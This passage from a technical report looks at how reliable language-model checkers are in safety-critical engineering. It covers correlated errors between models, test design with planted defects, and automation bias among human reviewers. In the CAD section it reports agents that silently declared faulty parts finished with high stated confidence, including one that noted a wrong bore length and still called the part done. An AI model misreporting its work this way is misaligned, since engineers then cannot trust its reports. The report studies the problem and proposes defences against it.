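A simple hand calculation would have given the right force. The water pushes evenly on the whole span of the wall, and the wall is symmetrical, so each end carries half the total load. If the load per metre is w and the span is L, the shear force at each end is wL/2. *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), a tutorial from the engineering simulation association NAFEMS, says that this calculation gives the shear force exactly and that the original designers apparently never did it. The owner's investigators concluded that the design would have been wrong even with the right forces, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis. But a result almost twice the computer's would have given the engineers good reason to look at that joint.

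### The arithmetic of two checks

Suppose two checks each miss 10% of defects. If their misses are independent, meaning that a miss by the first doesn't change the chance of a miss by the second, both checks will miss 1% of defects (0.1 × 0.1). Misses are rarely independent, since some defects are harder for any check to catch and two checks may share a source of error.

To include the dependence, score each check 1 for a miss and 0 for a catch. Let p be the miss rate of each check and r the correlation between the two scores, where 0 means no linear association and 1 means that they always miss the same defects. The chance that both miss is then

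p² + r·p(1 − p)

The first term is the result for independent checks. The second is the covariance of the scores, which equals r times the variance of each score, p(1 − p). With p = 0.1 and r = 0.5, the formula gives 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5%.

| Correlation between misses | Defects that both checks miss | Share of the first check's misses that the second catches |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
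| 0.2 | 2.8% | 72% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 54% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 8.2% | 18% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

The second check still helps at a correlation of 0.5, but an engineer who assumed the checks were independent would expect 1% of defects to get through, which is too low by a factor of 5.5. The factor is larger when the checks are more accurate. If each misses only 1% of defects, both would miss about one defect in 200 at a correlation of 0.5, compared with one in 10,000 if they were independent.

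In the steering project, the model missed 10 of the 40 defects, a rate of 25%. Adding a second model with the same miss rate would leave an average of 2.5 defects undetected if the two models' misses were independent, and 5.5 if the misses had a correlation of 0.4. Neither figure includes the 80-ampere limit, which models will accept, however many are used, if they check the design against it.

### How far different models make the same errors

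Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measured how much language models' errors overlap. None used engineering requirements, so their figures are only a rough guide for a supplier.

*JuryProbe* (Zhou and Lin, 2026) comes closest to the steering problem because it counts misses separately from false alarms. Zhou and Lin changed a number or a name in each of a set of true factual statements, then asked three small models from different companies whether the statements were true. The models' misses had an average correlation of 0.402 for changed numbers and 0.368 for changed names. All three models accepted the same false statement 3 times as often as they would have if their misses were independent for numbers, and 18 times as often for names.

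Larger models' errors can overlap just as much. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine models from seven companies 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. By the standard formula n/(1 + (n − 1)r), where n is the number of models and r is the average correlation, the nine models were worth 2.18 independent votes, and adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with less than one expected if their errors were independent. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1% of the time.

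Other tasks give different figures. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.206 among ten models that judged which of two answers was better, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 when models from three companies forecast future events. The forecasting figures probably overstate the problem for a supplier, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. For two requirements checkers, 0.2 to 0.4 seems a reasonable assumption until the supplier has measured their correlation.

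Better models may not make errors less correlated. Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. When they used one model to grade others' answers, it gave too much credit to less accurate models, especially those from its own provider. Buying the second checker from another company is therefore sensible, but it doesn't justify multiplying the two miss rates to estimate how often both checkers will miss an error.

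### Breaking the chain

The best time to catch the 80-ampere error is before anyone checks a design. For each safety-related number, a reviewer can ask where it came from, which vehicle it applies to and what happens if the real value is higher. Reviewing the project's 200 highest-severity requirements this way would take 100 hours, at half an hour each. The reviewer needs the original measurements, because nothing in the requirement itself gives a reason to doubt the 80. Assumptions need the same review. Boeing kept some of its assumptions in documents outside its requirements database, and the Joint Authorities Technical Review saw no obvious way for engineers to check that these assumptions still held as the design changed. It also found notes in the database that read like requirements but that Boeing had not marked for verification.

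The supplier should then freeze the approved requirements as a numbered version and record that version on every check, test and FMEA row. Tan asks for the same with any formal translation of a requirement, but notes that approval doesn't prove the translation is faithful. For AI tools, the record should also identify the model and its settings. Tetteh and colleagues' tool stores the model and settings with a digital fingerprint of the system description, so an engineer can later see whether the input has changed.

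With those records, a simple program can list every analysis that relies on an old version. If the supplier corrects 80 amperes to 120, the design check, the test and the FMEA row all go back for review. On the 737 MAX, such a program would have shown a safety assessment at Revision C and an aircraft at Revision E. This might not have changed the outcome, since Boeing had considered the low-speed change and decided that the assessment could stand. A re-check rule therefore also needs to require that someone outside the design team examine the reason whenever the team wants to leave an analysis as it is. The Joint Authorities Technical Review similarly recommended a safety group independent of the designers, with the authority to influence the design.

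For the second check, new information helps more than another opinion. When Zhou and Lin gave the same three models a trusted reference text for each statement, the number of false statements that all three accepted fell to zero. This was a best case, because every reference was relevant and correct. When a search program retrieved the references, the models still accepted fewer false statements, but also fewer true ones. A supplier would have to choose the reference carefully, because a second document that also gives 80 amperes would only confirm the error.

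A different method can provide the new information. After Sleipner A sank, the designers used the methods of 20 years earlier to design its replacement by hand rather than wait for corrected software, and it was ready to go to sea in 1993, as Collins and colleagues describe. In the steering project, a test engineer could raise the current past the required 80 amperes until the controller failed, and find its real limit of 100. A colleague could then measure the motor current in a prototype of the new car while someone turned the wheels against a kerb, and find that it reached 120. Comparing the two numbers would expose the problem even if neither engineer had read the requirement.

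## Measuring how often the tool is wrong

A supplier could use a checker for a year without learning how often it misses a defect. The supplier needs this miss rate to justify the tool's classification and to decide how much reading engineers can safely skip. Published miss rates come from other tasks and documents, but the supplier can measure its own by running the checker on material with known defects.

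### Building the test

Past projects are a good first source of test cases. They contain designs that failed a requirement, contradictions that someone noticed late, and faults that appeared on the test bench or in customers' cars. An engineer restores each document to its state before the discovery, then tests whether the checker finds the defect. These defects are realistic, but the collection leaves out defects that nobody found. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes the same bias in a voluntary reporting system for aviation incidents, which over-represents hazards that people noticed and survived.

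The supplier therefore plants defects as well. An engineer takes a requirement that the design meets, changes one thing and records the change. In the steering project, the engineer might raise the design's shut-off time from 80 to 180 milliseconds when the limit is 100, or delete the low-temperature condition from a test. The unchanged version stays in the set because the supplier can't count false alarms without items that have no defects. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) built similar pairs from more than 700 small programming tasks, each with one correct and one faulty program for the same written requirement.

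A few of the planted defects should be wrong requirements like the 80-ampere limit. The checker will probably miss them all, and recording those misses will show that a person has to check the requirements.

The measured miss rate depends heavily on which defects are in the test, which is the main reason to build the test from the firm's own documents. When Jin and Chen asked Mistral Small 3.1 for only a yes or no, it accepted 5% of the faulty programs in one public collection, 7% in another and 40% in a third. A supplier that relied on the first figure, but whose defects resembled those in the third collection, would underestimate the tool's miss rate by a factor of nearly eight.

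The people who develop the tool or write its prompts must not see the test, so they need a separate practice set. If they learn from the test that the tool misses deleted temperature conditions, they can tell it to look for them, and the score will rise more than the tool's general ability to find errors. Public test sets can also inflate the score, because a model may have seen the answers during training.

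### How many planted defects are enough

Suppose a checker's true miss rate is p. If the planted defects are independent, the chance that it catches all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n·ln(1 − p) = −2.996. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. A checker that catches all 100 planted defects could still miss 3% of such defects in use. To claim a miss rate under 1%, the supplier needs 299 planted defects and no misses. With one miss, it needs 473 defects, and with two, it needs 628.

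The supplier should do this calculation separately for each level of severity. If only 30 of the 300 defects are of the highest severity and the checker catches all 30, the supplier can claim only that the checker misses fewer than about 10% of defects at that level. Lowering that limit to 1% would take 300 defects of the highest severity, but the project has only 200 requirements at that level, so engineers would have to plant the rest in documents from earlier projects.

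The 300 defects also have to be different from one another. Thirty variations on each of ten mistakes give much less information, because a checker that misses one variation of a mistake will probably miss the others. Rodrigues, Rodrigues and Reddy G (2026) had this problem in *Done Is Not Correct*, where they tested AI agents that build CAD models on 156 attempts at only 13 tasks. Treating the attempts as independent put the failure rate between 9.5% and 20.4%. Allowing for the repeated tasks widened the range to 5.8% to 24.4%.

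### From the test to the project

Suppose the test shows that the steering supplier's checker catches 90% of unmet requirements and wrongly flags 15% of met ones. This is a more sensitive setting than the one that raised 90 flags and missed 10 defects. On the project's 2,000 requirements, the supplier should expect roughly this:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Requirement not met | 36 | 4 | 40 |
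| Requirement met | 294 | 1,666 | 1,960 |
| Total | 330 | 1,670 | 2,000 |

Only 36 of the 330 flags, or 11%, are real. This share is called precision, while the 90% is called recall and equals one minus the miss rate. Precision depends on how common defects are. In a test set where half the items were defective, 86% of the same checker's flags would be real. In the project, only 2% of the requirements are unmet, so false alarms far outnumber real defects among the flags. A vendor can therefore honestly quote a high precision from such a test set, even though engineers on the project will find that about nine in ten flags are false alarms.

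At ten minutes each, the 330 flags take 55 hours to review, compared with 15 hours for the 90 flags at the less sensitive setting. Reviewers find six more defects in the additional 40 hours. That is worth the time if one of the defects could make a car steer itself, but perhaps not if all six concern the wording of a diagnostic message.

The supplier could also look for misses directly, by having an engineer reread a random sample of the passes. A sample of 100 takes about 17 hours. The chance that it contains at least one of the four unmet requirements is

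1 − (1 − 100/1,670)⁴ ≈ 22%

So the engineer would find nothing in 78% of cases, even if they never overlook a defect. A clean sample is weak evidence that the passes are correct, because by the same 95% standard as before, it is compatible with nearly 50 unmet requirements among them, more unmet requirements than the entire design contains. The engineer would have to read about 880 passes, more than half of the total, for a 95% chance of including at least one of the four wrong passes.

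Planting defects measures the miss rate far more efficiently than random sampling, because every planted defect tests whether the checker will miss it. Random samples are still useful because they can turn up kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant.

### Judging code and requirements

Jin and Chen tested five models: GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 3.1. Each model read a requirement and a short program and decided, without running the program, whether it met the requirement. In one prompt, Jin and Chen asked only for a verdict. In a second, they also asked for an explanation, and in a third, they asked for both and for a corrected program whenever the verdict was no.

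The models rejected a lot of correct code. With the shortest prompt, GPT-4o wrongly rejected 26% of the correct programs in the HumanEval collection and passed 2.4% of the faulty ones. With the longest prompt, it passed no faulty programs but rejected 73% of the correct ones. In MBPP, a larger collection, the longest prompt cut the number of faulty programs it passed from 19 to almost none but raised the number of correct programs it rejected from 184 to 451. If the steering project's checker had a false-alarm rate of 73%, engineers would have to open more than 1,400 unnecessary flags.

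Longer prompts didn't always make a model stricter. When Mistral Small had to explain its verdicts on HumanEval, its misses rose from 7% to 15% and its false alarms fell slightly. Newer models weren't always better. With the shortest prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected 58% of the correct MBPP programs, while GPT-4o, released well over a year earlier, rejected 36%.

Jin and Chen also sorted 4,190 explanations for wrong rejections. Nearly half described a logic flaw that the program didn't have, and another 14% relied on a requirement that the model had made up. They propose running both the original program and the model's correction through tests, and using the results to decide which is right. This works for software, but a supplier can't run a written requirement, such as a sentence about overheating transistors, so an engineer has to decide.

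The programs were short and the tasks were standard exercises, so the exact rates won't carry over to steering controllers. Asking a model to find and fix problems also seems to make it report more of them, whether or not they exist, and that effect is more likely to carry over.

There is less evidence about misses in requirements work itself. In their August 2026 evaluation, Dąbrowski and colleagues first tested five small models (Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 Mini) on users' comments about software. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.74 for sorting comments into types of request and 0.55 for recognising comments about qualities such as reliability. When the models turned comments into requirements, they sometimes added things that no user had said.

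In the case study on linking, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 had to match project goals and task descriptions with 80,642 messages from developers' discussions, drawn from nine cases in the Rust programming language. Each model had to return the five most relevant passages. When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-5.5 was correct on 91% of the passages it linked to task descriptions and 73% of those it linked to broader goals. With the same prompt, DeepSeek-R1's score on task descriptions fell from 67% to 62%, though part of that drop may be chance because each setup ran only once.

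Those percentages measure precision. Dąbrowski and colleagues couldn't report recall, because nobody had a complete list of the correct links in the 80,642 messages. Recall matters more to a supplier, because nothing indicates when a link between a safety requirement and its test is missing.

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, faced the same difficulty with assurance cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe or secure. Each claim in an assurance case rests on narrower claims or on evidence such as test results. They had GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash review four cases, including one for an infusion pump and two for driving systems. With four review criteria, three prompts and five runs of each combination, this produced 960 reviews. There was no answer key, so one researcher rated each review for how informative, coherent and useful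 it was. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed closely by GPT-4.1.

Ratings like these can't be used to calculate a miss rate, but the infusion pump's case happened to contain real errors. Two different claims had the same label, G3. The claim that the design prevents overinfusion (too much of the drug) had no support, but the claim about underinfusion did. In one review, DeepSeek-R1 correctly reported the missing support, while Gemini 2.0 Flash reported that both claims lacked support. All four models sometimes overlooked unsupported claims, and none reliably found every duplicated label, though they consistently found at least half.

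A short conventional program would find every duplicated label every time, so the supplier should use one for that and save the language model for checks that a program can't do. It would also have been easy to delete the evidence for, say, 50 claims and count how many of the gaps each model found, so that the 960 reviews produced miss rates as well as opinions.

### Agents that build CAD models

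Rodrigues and colleagues could measure the agents' CAD models exactly, because a program can calculate their dimensions. They wrote 13 tasks for simple mechanical parts, such as a flange with a circle of bolt holes, and turned every requirement into one or more automatic checks, 122 in total. Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3.7-Max each tried every task three times under each arrangement. The researchers were looking for what they call silent failures, in which the agent delivers a valid solid and declares it finished, but the part fails at least one check.

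When the agents worked in a single step, they declared 153 of 156 attempts finished, and 22 attempts (14.1%) were silent failures. In a second arrangement, a program measured each version of the part and returned the dimensions, without the target values or a verdict. An agent could declare the part finished only after receiving the measurements of its final version. Silent failures fell to 5 of 156 (3.2%), and the share of correct parts rose from 64% to 78%.

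The rule about finishing seems to have mattered more than the measurements. When the agents got the same measurements but could declare a part finished without waiting for the last set, there were 14 silent failures instead of 5. That difference could just about be chance, but the agents' claims clearly became less reliable. Of the parts they called finished, 68% were correct, compared with 96% under the strict rule.

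Having the same model check the part in a separate step reduced silent failures to 4. But it also held back 11 correct parts, and the overall success rate was no better than with a single step. When the agents worked in a single step, their stated confidence was little help. It averaged 0.97, although only 64% of the parts were correct. With forced measurement or a separate checking step, stated confidence became a useful guide to whether a part was correct for three of the four models, but Qwen3.7-Max stayed close to full confidence whether the part was right or wrong. Across all the arrangements, stated confidence in the silently wrong parts still averaged 0.93.

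Measurement helps only if the agent acts on it. In one of the remaining failures, DeepSeek V3.2 made a bushing with a bore that measured 15 millimetres long instead of the required 30. The agent's final message mentioned that the bore was half the required length, but the agent still declared the part finished. A supplier can avoid this by having the measuring program compare the values with the requirement and automatically block any part that doesn't meet it.

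The researchers' answer key was wrong in places. Their first set of checks didn't measure hole depth, so it passed a plate 8 millimetres thick whose holes were only 5 millimetres deep. After they tightened the checks and regraded 519 stored attempts, 18 passes became failures and no failure became a pass. The regrading exposed 17 of the 48 silent failures in that collection. A mechanical engineer on the research team who hadn't written the checks then examined 81 parts without seeing the grades. Most of the disagreements between the engineer and the checks came from one bracket whose description allowed a depth of either 40 or 48 millimetres. Without that bracket, the silent-failure rates were 11.1% for a single step and 1.4% with forced measurement.

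The steering supplier should expect similar trouble with its planted defects. An engineer who didn't write the test items should check them, because some items labelled "sound" will contain real defects and some planted defects will be acceptable on another reading. An ambiguous item is itself a finding, since the factory could misread it too.

The more capable models failed silently less often. In a single step, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 10% of attempts and Qwen3.7-Max in 8%, compared with 21% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 18% for DeepSeek V3.2. With forced measurement, Sonnet had no silent failures in 39 attempts, which by the 3/n rule is consistent with a true rate of up to about 8%. A real steering housing would be harder than these tasks, which used common parts that the models had probably seen many times in training and never involved fitting several parts together.

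### Hazard analysis has no complete answer key

Although a program can measure a hole, no program can list everything that might go wrong with a car, and *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) gives three reasons. First, the right answer depends on where people use the product. An unexpected movement of a robot's arm is minor in a supervised factory cell but critical in the home of someone with dementia. Second, nobody can confirm that the list of hazards is complete before the product goes into use, and some failures become known only through accidents years later. Third, experienced engineers disagree for good reasons, and five of them would produce five different analyses of the same system.

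Researchers have therefore had to find substitutes for an answer key. The early studies mostly relied on experts' opinions. In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) used ChatGPT for systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) of automatic emergency braking and a system that manages electricity demand. STPA identifies when giving, omitting or mistiming a controller's command would be unsafe. They concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention because it was unreliable. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out STPA and a second method on their own. Both models had weaknesses, though ChatGPT's answers were generally more comprehensive.

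Collier, Gruss and Abrahams, in *How good are large language models at product risk assessment?* (2025), used ChatGPT 3.5 to write FMEA tables and safety advice for six consumer products with a history of recalls, including fire extinguishers, window blinds and bath toys. Product-safety professionals who judged the results thought ChatGPT was better at suggesting possible failures and remedies than at the other tasks, and that its advice was too generic and occasionally outlandish. Experts find it much harder to notice a missing row than to judge one that is in the table, so surveys like this measure false alarms better than misses.

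Comparing the output with an expert's finished analysis is better, provided the comparison is based on meaning. In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama and Gemini produce a hazard and operability study (HAZOP) from a diagram of a process plant's pipes and instruments. A HAZOP works through possible deviations, such as too much flow or too little pressure. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to an expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the accident scenarios in their worksheets made sense. A supplier shouldn't accept textual similarity as a measure of accuracy, because a worksheet can have the right headings and vocabulary and still describe accidents that couldn't happen.

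Siddique cites a benchmark by Dokas, *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026), as evidence that results vary significantly across hazard categories. An average over all hazards could therefore hide the fact that the tool misses most hazards in one category.

Wu and colleagues' set of car hazards comes closest to a proper test, because safety engineers had already rated every case. Two engineers reviewed each case independently and agreed on about 90% of the ratings and descriptions, and a senior engineer settled the rest. So engineers can agree on an answer key when someone has already specified the malfunction and the driving situation. However, the key covers only the rating of known hazards, not the search for unknown ones.

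The worst error in this test is rating a hazard as needing only ordinary quality management when the engineers assigned it an ASIL, because the strict development rules then don't apply. With three worked examples in the prompt, the nine models together made this error in 14.9% of the cases that had an ASIL. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, they made it in 41.0%. For hazards at ASIL C, the highest level in the collection, the rate rose from 10.8% to 39.2%.

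Overall accuracy can rise even when a model misses more of the dangerous cases. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share of cases for which one of the models, Qwen3.5-122B, gave the correct level from 24% to 53%, probably because a large share of the cases need only ordinary quality management and the model gave that answer more often. It also missed more of the dangerous cases, so a supplier that looked only at accuracy would have chosen the more dangerous prompt.

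Newer models have made less difference here than in CAD. Three years after ChatGPT 3.5 produced its FMEA tables, GPT-5.5 scored 0.978 out of 1 for naming the people at risk but only 0.200 for describing how the accident would unfold. The models often left out details that matter for the rating, such as a downhill slope or the distance to the car ahead. Wu and colleagues also wrote a few simple rules that used no language model, one of which gave the worst severity rating whenever a pedestrian or cyclist was involved. The rules did better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt at assigning the final safety level.

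The supplier can still estimate how often the tool misses hazards by taking finished hazard analyses from earlier projects, giving the tool only the system descriptions and counting how many of the known hazards it finds. An engineer has to compare the tool's hazards with the known ones, since two descriptions of the same hazard may share few words. The resulting miss rate is probably too low, because the count leaves out hazards that the engineers also overlooked. A low miss rate is therefore only weak evidence that the tool is reliable, though a high one is a reason to distrust it.

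### Testing again after a change

A measured error rate applies to one combination of model, prompt, settings and reference documents. In the experiments above, changing only the prompt to ask for an explanation doubled one model's misses, and asking for step-by-step reasoning nearly tripled the rate at which nine models underrated hazards. Both requests look like harmless improvements, and someone in the supplier's engineering department might add either one without telling anyone.

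The supplier should therefore repeat the test whenever any part of the combination changes, including the documents the tool searches for background, and it needs to know when such a change has happened. When Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own hazard-analysis tool, the dangers they found included a model call that the tool never logged, two documents attributed to different model versions, and guiding rules that changed between runs. With gaps like these, an engineer can't tell which test result applies to which verdict.

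After an update, the supplier should compare the two versions defect by defect and have an engineer look at every new miss. The overall miss rate can stay the same even when the new version misses different defects. Suppose both versions miss 30 of 300 planted defects, but the old version caught 20 of the 30 that the new version misses. If those 20 are all timing faults, and the supplier had cut back its manual review of timing because the old version handled it well, more timing faults could now go undetected even though the miss rate is still 10%.

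The test set also becomes less useful with reuse. Each time the developers learn what the tool missed, they learn a little about the hidden defects, and after several rounds they may be unintentionally tuning the tool to the test. Giving them only totals slows this. The supplier should also retire some of the defects after each round and plant new ones, starting with any real defect that the tool missed but was found by other means.

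## How people review work that a tool has already checked

A test with planted defects measures the checker on its own. In the project, an engineer sees the checker's verdict before deciding, and experiments show that this changes how people inspect the work. The engineer may accept a mistaken flag or search less carefully where the tool raised no flag. Most of the careful experiments come from mammography (X-ray screening for breast cancer), because biopsies and later screening rounds eventually show who had cancer.

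### When the tool raises no flag

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues (2004), in *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography*, studied R2 ImageChecker, a program that predates modern AI and marks suspicious areas on X-rays. CAD here means computer-aided detection, not computer-aided design. Twenty professional readers used the program to judge 60 cases, 30 of them cancers. The researchers had chosen the cases so that the program failed on 20 of the 30 cancers, marking either nothing or only the wrong place. Another 19 readers then judged the same cases without the program.

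| What the program did with the cancer | Correct decisions by readers with the program | Correct decisions by readers without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked the right place | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing | 21% | 46% |

The difference in the top row could be due to chance. Six of the cancers were probably invisible on the films, but excluding them still left a gap for unmarked cancers, at 33% against 54%. The main weakness is that the researchers couldn't randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's poor results.

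The readers had little idea that the program was failing. Ten of the 20 answered a questionnaire afterwards, and five of those ten thought the program's marks were more useful than in an earlier trial because fewer of them were distracting. Engineers could also be pleased with a checker that had become less sensitive.

Alberdi and colleagues suggest two explanations. Readers may have stopped searching early when they saw no marks, or they may have noticed something doubtful and dismissed it because the program hadn't marked it. Both are understandable, since the program placed about two marks on a typical case and a case without any was more likely to be healthy.

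Current software has a similar effect. In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases alone and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool from Lunit. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Eye-tracking showed that they fixated less often on these cases, 0.44 times a second instead of 0.47. That change is small compared with the drop in detection, so some readers may well have looked at the cancer and dismissed it.

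If the steering supplier's engineers reacted as strongly, an engineer who would have found seven of the ten defects that the model missed would find only four after seeing that the model had passed the requirements. Two checks are no longer independent once one reviewer sees the other's answer. When the supplier argued for putting the flagging use at TCL1, it assumed that engineers would read the passed requirements as carefully as before, and these experiments give good reason to doubt that.

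### When the tool gives a wrong answer

The Lunit tool's false alarms did less harm. On the 14 healthy cases that it wrongly marked, the readers' median rate of correct decisions rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. They seem to have looked at the marked areas and rejected many of the marks. But all the readers used the AI in the second session, so they may simply have become less willing to call women back, which would also have contributed to the missed cancers.

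People are easier to mislead when a tool gives them a complete answer than when it shows them where to look. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the researchers had prepared but presented as an AI system's. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built up trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong, compared with 80% and 20% for inexperienced radiologists. These figures don't show how the radiologists would have done without suggestions. A language model's judgment that a requirement is met, given with reasons, is more like these suggested ratings than like marks on an X-ray that show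 where to look.

Reviewers who form an opinion before seeing a tool's result can still be misled by it. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a 2026 experiment in which six radiologists in Milan read 200 mammograms. The researchers secretly shifted 30% of an AI system's ratings by one category. The radiologists followed a wrong rating in 36% of cases when they saw it before making their own decision, and changed a correct decision to match it in 34% when they saw it afterwards.

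Kunar (2022), in *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers*, found a clearer benefit. People missed fewer cancers, without raising more false alarms, when they searched the image before seeing the computer's marks. The two results are compatible because searching first ensures that the person has looked everywhere but doesn't stop them from giving in when the tool disagrees.

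A person can also reach the right judgement and still act on the tool's wrong one. In an October 2026 simulation, *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiology residents saw mistaken estimates from a language model. In 19.4% of the cases they had categorised correctly, they still changed the patient's treatment plan to follow the mistaken estimate. The equivalent in the steering project would be an engineer who notes that a requirement looks wrong but approves it anyway.

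The best-known experiment with a language model in office work involved 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, some of whom used GPT-4. According to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), it appeared as a working paper in September 2023 and in the journal *Organization Science* in March 2026. The researchers, Dell'Acqua and colleagues, designed one task to be beyond the model. Consultants had to recommend which of a company's brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet that looked complete and interviews that contained details needed to read it correctly. About 84% of those without AI got the answer right, and those with AI did 19 percentage points worse. Current models would probably solve that task, but the same kind of error occurred with the 80-ampere limit, where the figures in one document agreed and the correction was somewhere else.

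### Explanations, warnings and effort

Firms often ask a checker to explain its verdicts so that engineers can judge them. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) tested whether explanations help people do this. Online workers decided whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test, with help from RoBERTa, a language model much smaller than today's. Each version of the experiment had about 100 participants. For the reviews, the researchers chose examples on which the model was 84% accurate, roughly as good as people working alone. Participants got a bonus for accuracy, so they had a reason not to copy the model.

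On the beer reviews, people working alone were 82% accurate. When they saw the model's answer and its stated confidence, they reached 89%, better than people or the model alone. Adding an explanation did not change accuracy significantly (88%). Explaining the model's preferred answer made people more accurate when the model was right but less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects offset each other in the average. Even explanations written by a person didn't raise overall accuracy. Highlighting evidence for the two most likely answers made people less likely to follow the model's mistakes, but it also reduced the benefit when the model was right.

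The Milan experiment seems to contradict this. When the radiologists also saw heatmaps of the areas that had influenced the AI, they followed wrong ratings in 18% of cases instead of 36%. But all six had already read the same images twice before the heatmap session, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A heatmap also directs the radiologist back to the image, whereas a reviewer can read a paragraph explaining why a requirement is met instead of reading the requirement itself.

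Warnings only sometimes reduce over-reliance on a tool. Kunar and Watson (2023), in *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, found that telling people about the software's drawbacks had no effect at first, but a stronger warning with firmer instructions reduced their over-reliance. Tan cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that concluded that over-reliance affects experts as well as beginners and that training alone doesn't prevent the resulting errors.

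The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected an AI system's wrong suggestions less often when a correction took extra work. Many review forms have this bias built in. For example, a form favours the tool's answer if an engineer can accept a pass with one click but has to write a paragraph to reject it.

### Why people miss rare defects

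Defects in the requirements that a tool has passed would be hard for a reviewer to find even without automation bias, because they are so rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes the first experiment on this low-prevalence effect, in which Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target. People missed 7% of targets when 50% of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026) cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists, airport security staff and drivers watching for hazards.

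Part of the explanation is that people demand stronger evidence for something they rarely see. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, analyse this with signal detection theory, which separates how well someone can tell targets from non-targets and how much evidence they need before reporting one. Suppose a share π of items contain a target, and a miss costs C times as much as a false alarm. To keep the total cost lowest, a searcher should report a target when the evidence is at least

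(1 − π) / (π·C)

times as likely to come from an item with a target as from one without. If the two errors cost the same, this threshold is 1 when half the items have targets and 99 when 1% do. In the simplest version of the theory, where the evidence follows two bell curves of equal width, a searcher who misses 7% of targets at the first threshold would miss about 53% at the second. Wolfe's participants missed 30%, so they raised their threshold by less than that rule would require. Missing rare targets can therefore be a sensible response for someone who treats misses and false alarms as equally bad. For a defect that could make a car steer itself, C should be very large and the threshold correspondingly low.

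In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for targets that appeared in either 10% or 50% of trials. They attribute most misses of the rarer targets to wandering attention.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes several attempted remedies, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to respond more slowly. The only one that improved detection of rare targets was giving people short bursts of searches in which targets were common and they learned whether they had been right. This also increased false alarms.

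In the steering project, about 0.5% of the checker's passes are wrong, or 0.24% at the more sensitive setting. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts the rate in breast screening at three or four cancers per 1,000 women, so an engineer rereading the passes is looking for defects about as rare as the cancers a radiologist looks for. Defects among the passes become rarer as the checker improves. The laboratory figures shouldn't be applied directly to this work, since people in those experiments glanced at pictures, while an engineer spends ten minutes on each requirement. But a reader's attention can easily wander during 318 hours of reading with only ten defects to find.

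### When people with AI do better

Despite automation bias, people do better on average with AI than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, almost all from before firms had models like GPT-4. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 in Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the spread of individual results. But they did worse, by 0.23, than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

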